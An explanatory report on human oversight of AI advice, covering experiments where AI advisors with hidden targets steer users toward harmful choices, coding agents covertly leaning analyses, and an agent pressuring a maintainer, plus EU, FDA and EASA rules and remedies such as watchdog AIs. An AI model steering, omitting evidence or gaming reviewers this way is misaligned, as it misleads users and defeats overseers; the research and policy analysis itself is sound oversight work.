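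Checking an AI agent's numbers may not reveal that it leans one way. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same data and hypothesis, along with a prompt that gave them a prior belief about the answer. The estimated effects barely moved, but the agents changed their methods, and one reversed its final verdicts. An auditor who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the prompt had no effect. The two agents also changed different parts of the analysis, so an audit designed around one could miss the other's changes.

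### Whether honest argument can be manipulation

Claude Code steered the analysts in a direction they didn't know about. This would count as manipulation only if it also bypassed or impaired their assessment, which is harder to establish. The agent argued honestly, and the analysts had the training to judge its arguments and could test its numbers. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, much of this would count as rational persuasion, because the evidence had to hold up under scrutiny.

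People scrutinise an argument partly according to who makes it. A judge who listens to a prosecutor expects to hear the other side from the defence. An analyst who believes her assistant is neutral has less reason to ask for the other side, so hiding the assistant's lean can weaken her scrutiny even if every sentence is true. This impairs her oversight less than a missing sensor reading would.

Telling people that an AI's advice leans one way may not restore their scrutiny. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling participants that the bank would profit from their choice made no difference.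 People who get such a warning know the advice may be biased, but they still have to work out which parts to discount.

The leans in the trial are better described as undisclosed steering than as manipulation, because they served no aim. A coin flip determined them, and nobody gained from what the co-operative did. If a company that sold advice to farmers had picked the same leans to keep the programme running, "manipulation" would fit much better, even though the analysts would have read the same arguments. A model might also acquire a lean in training that nobody chose. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry about this case in particular, because such a lean could settle questions in science and policy, including research meant to keep AI safe.

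### The PNAS experiment

*Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 14 September 2026, reports an experiment on AI advice with a clearer hidden aim. An earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail. The researchers gave each of 233 people three hypothetical problems. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others considered how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

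Every problem had one option designed to be best and three designed to be harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that didn't exist, one that exceeded the user's needs and budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked with an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

The advisors all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had the participant's personality profile. One had instructions to help the user without bias. Another had a hidden target among the harmful options. It was told it would earn 100 points if the user ended up preferring the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same scoring and a list of established manipulation tactics.

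The two misaligned advisors multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. If 25% of people would choose badly after neutral advice, the odds are one to three. Multiplying those odds by five gives five to three, or 62.5% of people, which is 2.5 times as many rather than five times.

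Most participants still described the misaligned advisors as helpful. The table also shows how many mentioned, without being asked, that the advisor might have a hidden motive. Those figures come from the earlier version of the paper.

| Advisor | Helpful (purchases) | Helpful (emotional) | Suspected a motive (purchases) | Suspected a motive (emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
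| Hidden target | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden target and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the effect. It may have made the advisor easier to notice in the purchase problems, but the two percentages represent only about 5 and 11 people in groups of 38, so the difference could be due to chance. An advisor that only argues for its target might therefore be as effective as one that also uses flattery and guilt, and harder to catch. More people may have been suspicious than the table shows, because the researchers never asked them whether they were.

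Unlike the analysts' choices, these included an answer the researchers had designed to be wrong, so they could measure harm. But the participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly, and were judging unbranded products on behalf of an imaginary user. People may be harder to influence when a decision has real consequences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) studied donation decisions with real incentives. Participants decided after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants found the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the groups. If some advisors encouraged giving and others discouraged it, their effects could have cancelled out. People may also have firmer views about charity than about how to weight farms.

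### Approving an agent's work

Someone who approves an agent's finished work may see less than the analysts in the trial did. They were asked to make each analytical decision, but an agent can settle many such choices in its code and present only the result. The research institute Data & Society (2026) calls the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Its primer on overseeing agents describes oversight as supervising them so that people can recognise and address their failures. A reviewer looking for failures could approve a lean without noticing it, because a lean can come from defensible choices rather than failures.

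Four decisions with two options each allow 16 analyses. If people chose at random, one analysis in 16 would match the agent's lean on every decision. If each decision had an independent 86% chance of matching, about 55% of analyses would match on all four. A manager who receives the recommendation sees only one of the 16 analyses. She can reject it, but she has nothing to compare it with unless somebody runs some of the others. A second agent might not help her if it runs on the same model and leans the same way.

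Her organisation might require her to write down why she approved the work. The trial suggests that such a record is weak evidence of independent judgement, since most participants gave the agent's reasons as their own. It might be better for her to record which other choices she considered and whether they would have changed the result.

People seem to be more careful about letting an AI act than about asking for its opinion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisors whose answers to everyday dilemmas were based on the participant's own values. Participants rejected all three advisors 12% of the time when they would only consult the one they chose, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. That caution is sensible, but it would not have protected the analysts, who made every decision themselves and still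 followed the agent on most of them.

When participants chose whom to ask for advice, their most common choice (40%) was an advisor that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Willingness to hear disagreement is a good quality in a reviewer, but it might also let an agent make a recommendation more acceptable by arguing for it in terms of the reviewer's own priorities. Park and colleagues measured which advisors people preferred but did not test whether people would follow the advice.

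Open pressure gives a reviewer more to object to than a reasonable argument does. In a 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, for example, an AI agent pressured a software maintainer to approve a change, and a human reviewer stopped it.

### From the lab to the workplace

Wright points out that the analysts knew statistics but not farming. A board member who had argued for years about whether large farms should count for more would probably have been harder to persuade. At work, colleagues may challenge an analysis, and the analyst may have to defend it long after the agent has finished. But a deadline may leave her no time to try the other method, or she may have come to trust the agent after using it for months.

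How strongly the agents people use at work lean is even less certain. The researchers gave their agent a side on every decision and had it make the best case for that side, so the 86% figure measures how experts responded to a lean but not how often they will encounter one. An ordinary agent might present both options evenly, or favour different options at different times, and would then have little consistent influence. A developer could find out by giving an agent the same judgement calls many times and recording what it recommends.

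The experiment used coin flips to measure the effect of the agent's lean but didn't compare it with the effect of a person's, so a confident human colleague might have persuaded the analysts just as often. But colleagues have different preferences, so their influence partly cancels out across many teams. If thousands of analysts use the same agent and it has a consistent lean, it will push them all the same way.

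## Laws that make human review the safeguard

The analysts in that trial were free to reject everything their agent suggested, and several laws treat that freedom as a safeguard. UN Regulation No. 171 does so for driver assistance, the EU's AI Act for many other uses of AI, and American law for some medical software. Europe's proposed rules for AI in aviation do too. The rules make different assumptions about what information a person has when she decides whether to refuse.

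### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as hiring, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure. The pipeline software probably counts as critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

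Under clause (a), the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. Most of what she knows about the limits will come from the provider, and she will usually monitor the system through screens the provider designed, so she may not notice what those screens leave out.

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations. Awareness may not help much, since a course in AI literacy did not stop flawed ChatGPT advice from misleading physicians in Pakistan.

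Clause (c) requires that the operator be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. If the tool is an explanation that the system writes about itself, it comes from the same source as the output the operator is trying to judge.

Clause (d) requires that the operator be able, in any particular situation, to choose not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The clause sets no minimum time for that decision.

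Clause (e) adds a stop button or similar way to halt the system in a safe state. This works better for a pipeline than for an aircraft avoiding a collision.

None of the five clauses requires that the human reviewer have evidence beyond what the system selects or produces. A strict regulator could still demand such evidence, because a person who sees only the system's own account can hardly oversee the system effectively. But a provider could argue that good documentation, a training module and a working override button satisfy every clause.

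Article 14 comes closest to requiring an independent check in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. An organisation may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. Both could still be comparing the same two images, chosen by the system, although people are better at judging a face for themselves than a pressure curve. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

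Providers do not have to comply with any of this yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. They now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

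### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the same Act bans some manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's timeline. A company that violates the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

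- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She then decides something she would not otherwise have decided.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, either to her or to someone else.

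The words "or to someone else" extend the ban to most situations in which an operator protects other people. A system could break the ban by deceiving a doctor in a way that harms a patient.

The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they let it "game" human feedback, much as the booking assistant learned to hide errors from simulated users. They also cite EU consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a decision. A vendor that displays only true readings could therefore still be deceiving the operator.

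The ban mostly doesn't cover unintentional errors. A chatbot that occasionally invents facts may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive fields such as health.

The threshold for harm is fairly high. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Injury, serious psychological harm and large financial losses can qualify, while bruises and temporary discomfort usually do not. Under the guidelines, regulators should also interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are large.

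A hospital that knowingly used the adversarial assistant from the neurocritical care experiment would probably meet all four conditions. The law is less clear about weak steering that affects many decisions. Practice Fusion's alert probably would not count as AI, since the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. But a learned system could have the same effect. The alert had little effect on any one physician's prescribing, and the guidelines exclude "a minor influence". A regulator could argue that the influence was decisive for each patient who received an extra prescription, but would struggle to identify those patients.

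The agents that favored one side in the farm analysis would almost certainly be legal, because they argued honestly and nobody could show that either recommendation was harmful.

### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can exempt software from regulation altogether. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as one. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets four criteria:

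1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It is intended to let her "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Developers of exempt software do not need FDA clearance or approval to sell it, and the clinician's review takes the place of the agency's.

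FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains what the agency considers reviewable. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. It recommends telling the clinician what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it uses. It also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, including the data and the results of any clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected.

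Two of the FDA's examples show software failing to give a clinician what she needs to review its recommendations. One recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The clinician can't tell what information it used from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble her own patients or which factors drove the result. The other ranks treatments for depression, but she can't read the full studies behind the ranking or see which ones best match her patient.

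The FDA does not accept clinician review as a safeguard for urgent decisions because, according to its guidance, automation bias increases under time pressure and a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis or a stroke therefore counts as a device, as does software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours. A tool that estimates longer-term risk may escape regulation. Article 14 makes no such exception for urgent decisions.

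According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth in January without changing its practical effect. The agency still has not defined "time-critical".

The revision also relaxed the rule that exempt software must offer a list of options, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a tool may name one antibiotic for the clinician to consider. This spares her a list padded with bad choices, but it also removes a reminder that there may be alternatives and in effect lets the developer decide whether there are any.

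The guidance does not cover the labelling rules for decision support distributed on a drug company's behalf. It also does not recommend disclosing who paid for a recommendation, which is what doctors most needed to know about Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts.

### When the advisor writes the explanation

Suppose a hospital's language-model assistant recommends drug A for a patient. It lists her age and test results, attaches the full reports of three trials and explains how each one applies to her. It leaves out a fourth trial, which found that drug A is dangerous for people with weak kidneys, a condition she has.

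A clinician who reads all three reports will find that they support the recommendation. She has then reviewed its basis, but the assistant chose what to give her as that basis, much as the prosecutor in the persuasion model chose which tests to order.

The FDA's guidance partly addresses this problem. It says that recommendations should rest on information that omits nothing material, and in one example the software also explains how it selected the studies. The assistant would fail that standard, but nobody could tell from its explanation. To find the omission, someone would have to search for the fourth trial without the assistant's help. If the developer has treated the software as exempt, the FDA may never have examined it.

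The clinician can check some parts of such an explanation by comparing the test results with the laboratory's records and looking up the trials. But if the assistant writes that it found no other relevant studies, or that the patient's kidneys didn't affect its choice, she has nothing to check that against. A language model can also write a convincing justification that doesn't describe how it reached its answer.

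A developer could make the explanation more reliable by publishing a fixed rule for selecting studies and applying it to every patient. Outsiders could then test the rule, and the assistant would be more like the committed sender in the persuasion model. If the assistant instead writes a new justification each time, its explanation is closer to cheap talk.

Even an accurate account of how a developer built and tested a model might not reveal manipulation, because the same account could have described both the helpful and the harmful assistant in the neurocritical care experiment.

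Clinicians may also lack the time to review recommendations in ordinary care. A choice of long-term medication isn't time-critical in the FDA's sense, but the clinician's appointments may last only 15 minutes. If she has three trial reports to read and each takes 20 minutes, she needs an hour to review one recommendation. The statutory test is whether the developer intended to enable a review, and it doesn't require evidence that clinicians carry one out. In its guidance, the FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether their design works for users.

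### Levels of AI in aviation

The AI Act affects aviation mainly through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation law, so the European regulator, EASA, is writing its own detailed requirements. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) described four levels of AI, based on how the system and the human divide the work.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
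|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information that is not linked to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1: assistance | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | Decides |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees it |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

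An AI system that gave the same kind of advice as the flight director on Air France 447, which did not use AI, would be at Level 1. An AI autopilot that flew a collision-avoidance manoeuvre unless the pilot overrode it would be at Level 2, where the human has an objection veto.

A low level does not mean the human has good information. The pipeline software would be at Level 1 because the operator decides whether to open the valve, even though the software supplies everything she sees.

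EASA seems to recognise the problem. The paper says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

EASA also proposes an exemption for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. This is stricter than the FDA's exemption, which requires only that a clinician be able to review the advice, not that anyone does so. Full verification is safer but expensive, and for some tools checking every output would cost more than the tool saves.

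The rules are still proposals. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA published draft specifications for Levels 1 and 2 in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. Separate draft guidance from EASA (2026), open for comment until 12 August, extends the framework to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

### The cost of disagreeing

An operator who has the right to reject an AI's advice may still decide that doing so is too risky for her. Researchers tested the legal risk with mock juries in malpractice cases against radiologists, as Bettelheim reported in November 2026. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that an AI had flagged, the patient died,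 and 78.7% sided with the plaintiff.

Both figures were higher than when the AI had missed the problem too. Bettelheim does not give the rates for those cases, so the size of the difference is unclear. The jurors were also deciding simulated cases, and there are few real precedents for comparison.

A radiologist might reasonably conclude that agreeing with the AI protects her. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that she considers normal, and 4 of them do show an abnormality. If she overrides every flag, she spares 96 patients an unnecessary follow-up, but hardly anyone will notice. The other 4 patients may be harmed, and their records will show that the AI was right. If she accepts every flag, 96 patients have a follow-up they didn't need, but she has much less to fear in court. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that radiologists will practice this kind of defensive medicine.

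An advisory AI system could exploit a doctor's caution about lawsuits. If the vendor profits from follow-up scans, it has a reason to make the system flag more cases. Each flag creates a record that a lawyer could use against a doctor who ignores it, so the doctor might order the scan without being persuaded that the flag is correct.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Bernstein and his colleagues also found that doctors could reduce their legal risk by double-checking the AI's results, if they have time. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Protection from liability would make it easier for doctors to disagree with an AI, but if it also covered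 those who accepted bad advice, it could give them less reason to check the AI's work.

The same fear affects operators outside medicine. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), observes that people may choose not to override a system because they worry about the consequences if it turns out to be right. Article 14 gives an overseer the power to override the system but does not protect her if she does so in good faith and is wrong.

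### The dispute over blame

The case for human review rests on more than the number of errors people catch. A person can consider facts that a system was never given. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claim from someone whose hardship does not appear in any document, which an automated system should pass to a human. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes moral judgments about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks, and a highly accurate system may still make such judgments poorly.

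Human review also makes someone answerable for a decision. A patient can ask a doctor why she chose a treatment, and a regulator can discipline her if she chose it carelessly. A rejected applicant can ask an official to reconsider. This accountability is a good reason to keep a person involved even when she rarely changes the outcome, but only if she can give her own reasons for the decision. In the farm experiment, most of the analysts justified their choices with their agent's arguments.

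Critics reply that the arrangement can shift blame onto the operator without making anyone safer. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples was the crash of Air France Flight 447.

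Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found a similar pattern in medicine, where people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulators. They saw the physician as controlling how the technology was used, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". Gaube and colleagues support human oversight but warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

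Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight. He argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes how police in Durham, England, used an algorithm to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the algorithm's recommendation. The EDPS suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

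Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong when errors are obvious, like the extreme doses that most physicians stopped in the sepsis simulation. It fits manipulation better, because a manipulative system can hide its errors.

The operator does not always take all the blame, as the Benavides verdict and the charges against Practice Fusion and Purdue show. But without the companies' internal emails and contracts, the records of Practice Fusion's pain alert would mostly have shown doctors choosing to prescribe opioids.

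Green would put the burden of proof on the institution that wants to use the system. It would have to justify using the system and evaluate it, and a democratic body would then review and approve the plan. A human could still examine individual cases, but regulators would not assume that this made the system safe. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Green's approach for European policy. The democratic body would need evidence from the developer, though, and Practice Fusion's dispute with its outside overseers suggests that a company may be slow to provide it.

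## Ways to protect the veto, and how they have fared in tests

Green proposes requiring institutions to justify their human reviewers with evidence. An institution would then need to know how often its reviewers catch the errors its advisor actually makes. Measuring the advisor and the operator separately and multiplying the results can understate the risk, because the advice may change how many errors the operator catches. Suppose 2% of the pipeline software's proposals are unsafe, and the operator stopped 90% of unsafe proposals in a test where she had her own view of the valve. At those rates, 0.2% of all proposals would be unsafe and get through. If the software's advice lowers her catch rate to 10%, 1.8% get through, which is 180 unsafe actions in 10,000 proposals instead of 20.

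A second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. If she also catches 90% and her misses are unrelated to the first operator's, only 2 of the 10,000 get through, but if the same screen misleads both of them in the same way, all 180 get through.

Overall accuracy can completely hide an operator's failure to catch bad recommendations. When 2% of recommendations are bad, an operator who approves everything makes the right decision 98% of the time but catches none of the bad ones.

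### Deciding before seeing the advice

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to make the operator commit to a judgement before seeing the advice, a kind of technique called cognitive forcing. A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested it. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers cut the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%.

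The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the final block, the AI was wrong every time, so physicians could be right only by overruling it. The researchers had also mismatched the audio and visual cues. Physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, the gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that judging first protected them.

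Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. The study covered one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed more abruptly than most real systems do, which should have made the failure easier to notice.

Other trials of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions, but also an experiment with 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, where three versions of it failed. The results may depend on how good the operator's first answer is. The intensive care physicians in the sepsis simulation knew roughly what dose they would give, so an extreme recommendation looked wrong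 to them. Someone who is unsure what she heard through a stethoscope has a weaker judgment of her own to set against the AI's advice.

An advisor that argues can also talk an operator out of her first answer, as Claude Code did with many of the farm analysts. Recording the first answer is still useful, because an auditor can then count how often people abandon a correct judgement and check whether their answers keep shifting in the same direction.

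### A second AI to assist or warn

If the operator can't check the advice alone, another AI might help her. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this with 416 people and 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were about AI behaviour, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people.

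One assistant, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other, based on Google's Gemini, split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how often the human groups answered correctly.

| Questions | Help offered | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
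| All | Smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those the model got wrong on its own | Candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Those the model got wrong on its own | Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans | Candidate answers | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Unsafe plans | Smaller questions | 89.7% | 84.9% |

With the assistants, people corrected far fewer of the model's errors, the cases where oversight is needed most. Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on the questions the model got right, by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 with smaller questions. An organisation that measured only the average might therefore conclude that the assistants were harmless or even slightly useful.

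Offering alternatives did not solve this. When the first assistant's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, people who picked from the list on questions about lying models chose the right candidate only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The second assistant often left people little to work out. On questions about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

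The comparison is observational, so the assistants may not have caused the whole drop. Shi and colleagues also sorted the questions by what each model answered on its own, which sometimes differed from what the assistant told people.

The same data give a good reason to keep an unassisted person involved. On 12.7% of all questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. If someone could always tell which of the two to believe, accuracy would rise from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. A second model would add less than a person would, because Sonnet and Gemini shared more of their mistakes with each other than either did with people. But choosing between the human and AI answers is difficult. The researchers tried automatic rules for doing so in 260 configurations. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the results, the combination averaged 0.3 points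 below the better of the two sources.

A second AI could instead monitor the first and warn the operator about manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one and tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot flattered them, favoured certain brands or added content they had not asked for. Without the second AI, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained such tactics. When it warned them as the tactic appeared, they followed 53.7%.

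Requiring people to write a response to the warning added no detectable benefit, and an earlier briefing on manipulative tactics did not significantly reduce compliance. The effective warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so asking operators whether they feel manipulated would be a poor test of such a warning.

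The watcher was separate from the chatbot, which matters if the advisor has a hidden aim. But the watcher could assess only what appeared in the conversation. Without access to the sensor, it would be unable to detect that the pipeline software had left out a reading.

### Evidence from a separate source

Agreement between an operator and her advisor is reassuring only if they used different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't.

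Suppose 100 out of 100,000 people have a disease. A physician flags 70 of them, along with 999 healthy people, so a person she flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If an equally accurate AI uses unrelated evidence, both flag 49 of the sick and about 10 of the healthy, and the chance rises to 83% for a person they both flag. If the AI instead reads the same scan in the same way as the physician, it flags the same 1,069 people, and the chance stays at 6.5%. A physician who mistook its agreement for an independent second opinion would think the chance was 83%.

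Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who thinks an AI has confirmed her diagnosis when both are wrong. This can happen even if the AI is not deceptive, but Amin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a persuader can exploit the error. An advisor could try to win approval by restating the operator's own evidence in different words.

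Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when such an operator would be better off without an AI. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, and β the weight she gives its advice, where 1 means she takes it at full value. If she ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI makes her less accurate whenever

λ > 1 − β/2.

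If the operator gives the AI's advice full weight, it can make her judgment worse once she already has more than half of the AI's evidence. If she has 90% of that evidence, the AI must be at least 80% as well informed as she is for its advice to help. If she gives the advice half weight, 60% is enough. Discounting the advice therefore protects her from counting the same evidence twice, but it also wastes good advice.

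The researchers then looked for the bias in an existing experiment, in which people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap between people's own evidence and the AI's. However, people already had only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence, so they had little to count twice. They gave the AI's information only about 28% of the ideal weight, and those helped by GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone.

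The risk may be greater in radiology, because radiologists and diagnostic software often examine the same image. An experiment by the MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did not account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's predictions, and that they gave the AI too little weight.

Checking evidence that was not selected by the advisor can expose both honest errors and manipulation, but gathering that evidence takes time and effort. The pipeline operator can phone a technician before reopening one valve, but probably not before each of 10,000 reopenings.

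### Explanations, and help without a recommendation

Explanations can help an operator check a recommendation, but in research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, they made people more likely to accept wrong advice. In another set of five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An operator can check a highlighted crack in a photograph of a pipe at a glance, but verifying a paragraph on why a pressure drop is harmless may take as long as making the original diagnosis. If the advisor is manipulative, its explanation is also part of the manipulation.

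Software can support the operator's reasoning without recommending anything. Shi and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they received its search results and evidence but not its verdict. In a study cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people judged information better when a system phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained its reasoning. The pipeline screen might show the readings and the question "Which of these would look different if there were a leak?" instead of "probable sensor fault".

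Showing the operator a list of readings without a diagnosis removes the verdict that would anchor their judgment, so it should help with unintentional errors. It protects less against an advisor that selects which evidence to show, because software that omits a reading from its diagnosis can also omit it from the list.

### Training, practice and incentives

All these protections need an operator who still knows how to do the task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI erodes that knowledge, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. A pipeline operator who used to diagnose leaks every week, but now approves the software's diagnoses, may not recognise a wrong one.

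Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep practising the underlying work. They also want developers to build in pauses and displays that help a person catch up on what the agent is doing. These proposals draw on research on automation, and it isn't yet clear how much they would raise catch rates for AI agents.

Few trials follow people for long enough to show how repeated use of an algorithm changes their behaviour. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. To measure lost skill, they propose comparing people who used an algorithm and then had it taken away with people who never had it. Comparing long-time users with first-time users would show whether people become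 more careless or more discerning.

Practice at finding errors can help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised coding agents whose work contained hidden defects, such as faulty logic for refunds. They found and fixed the defect in 27.8% of first-round tasks and 51.4% of second-round tasks. In the second round, their checks were better aimed and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. In 5 of the 35 cases where a participant's check exposed the defect, the participant did not realise what the result meant.

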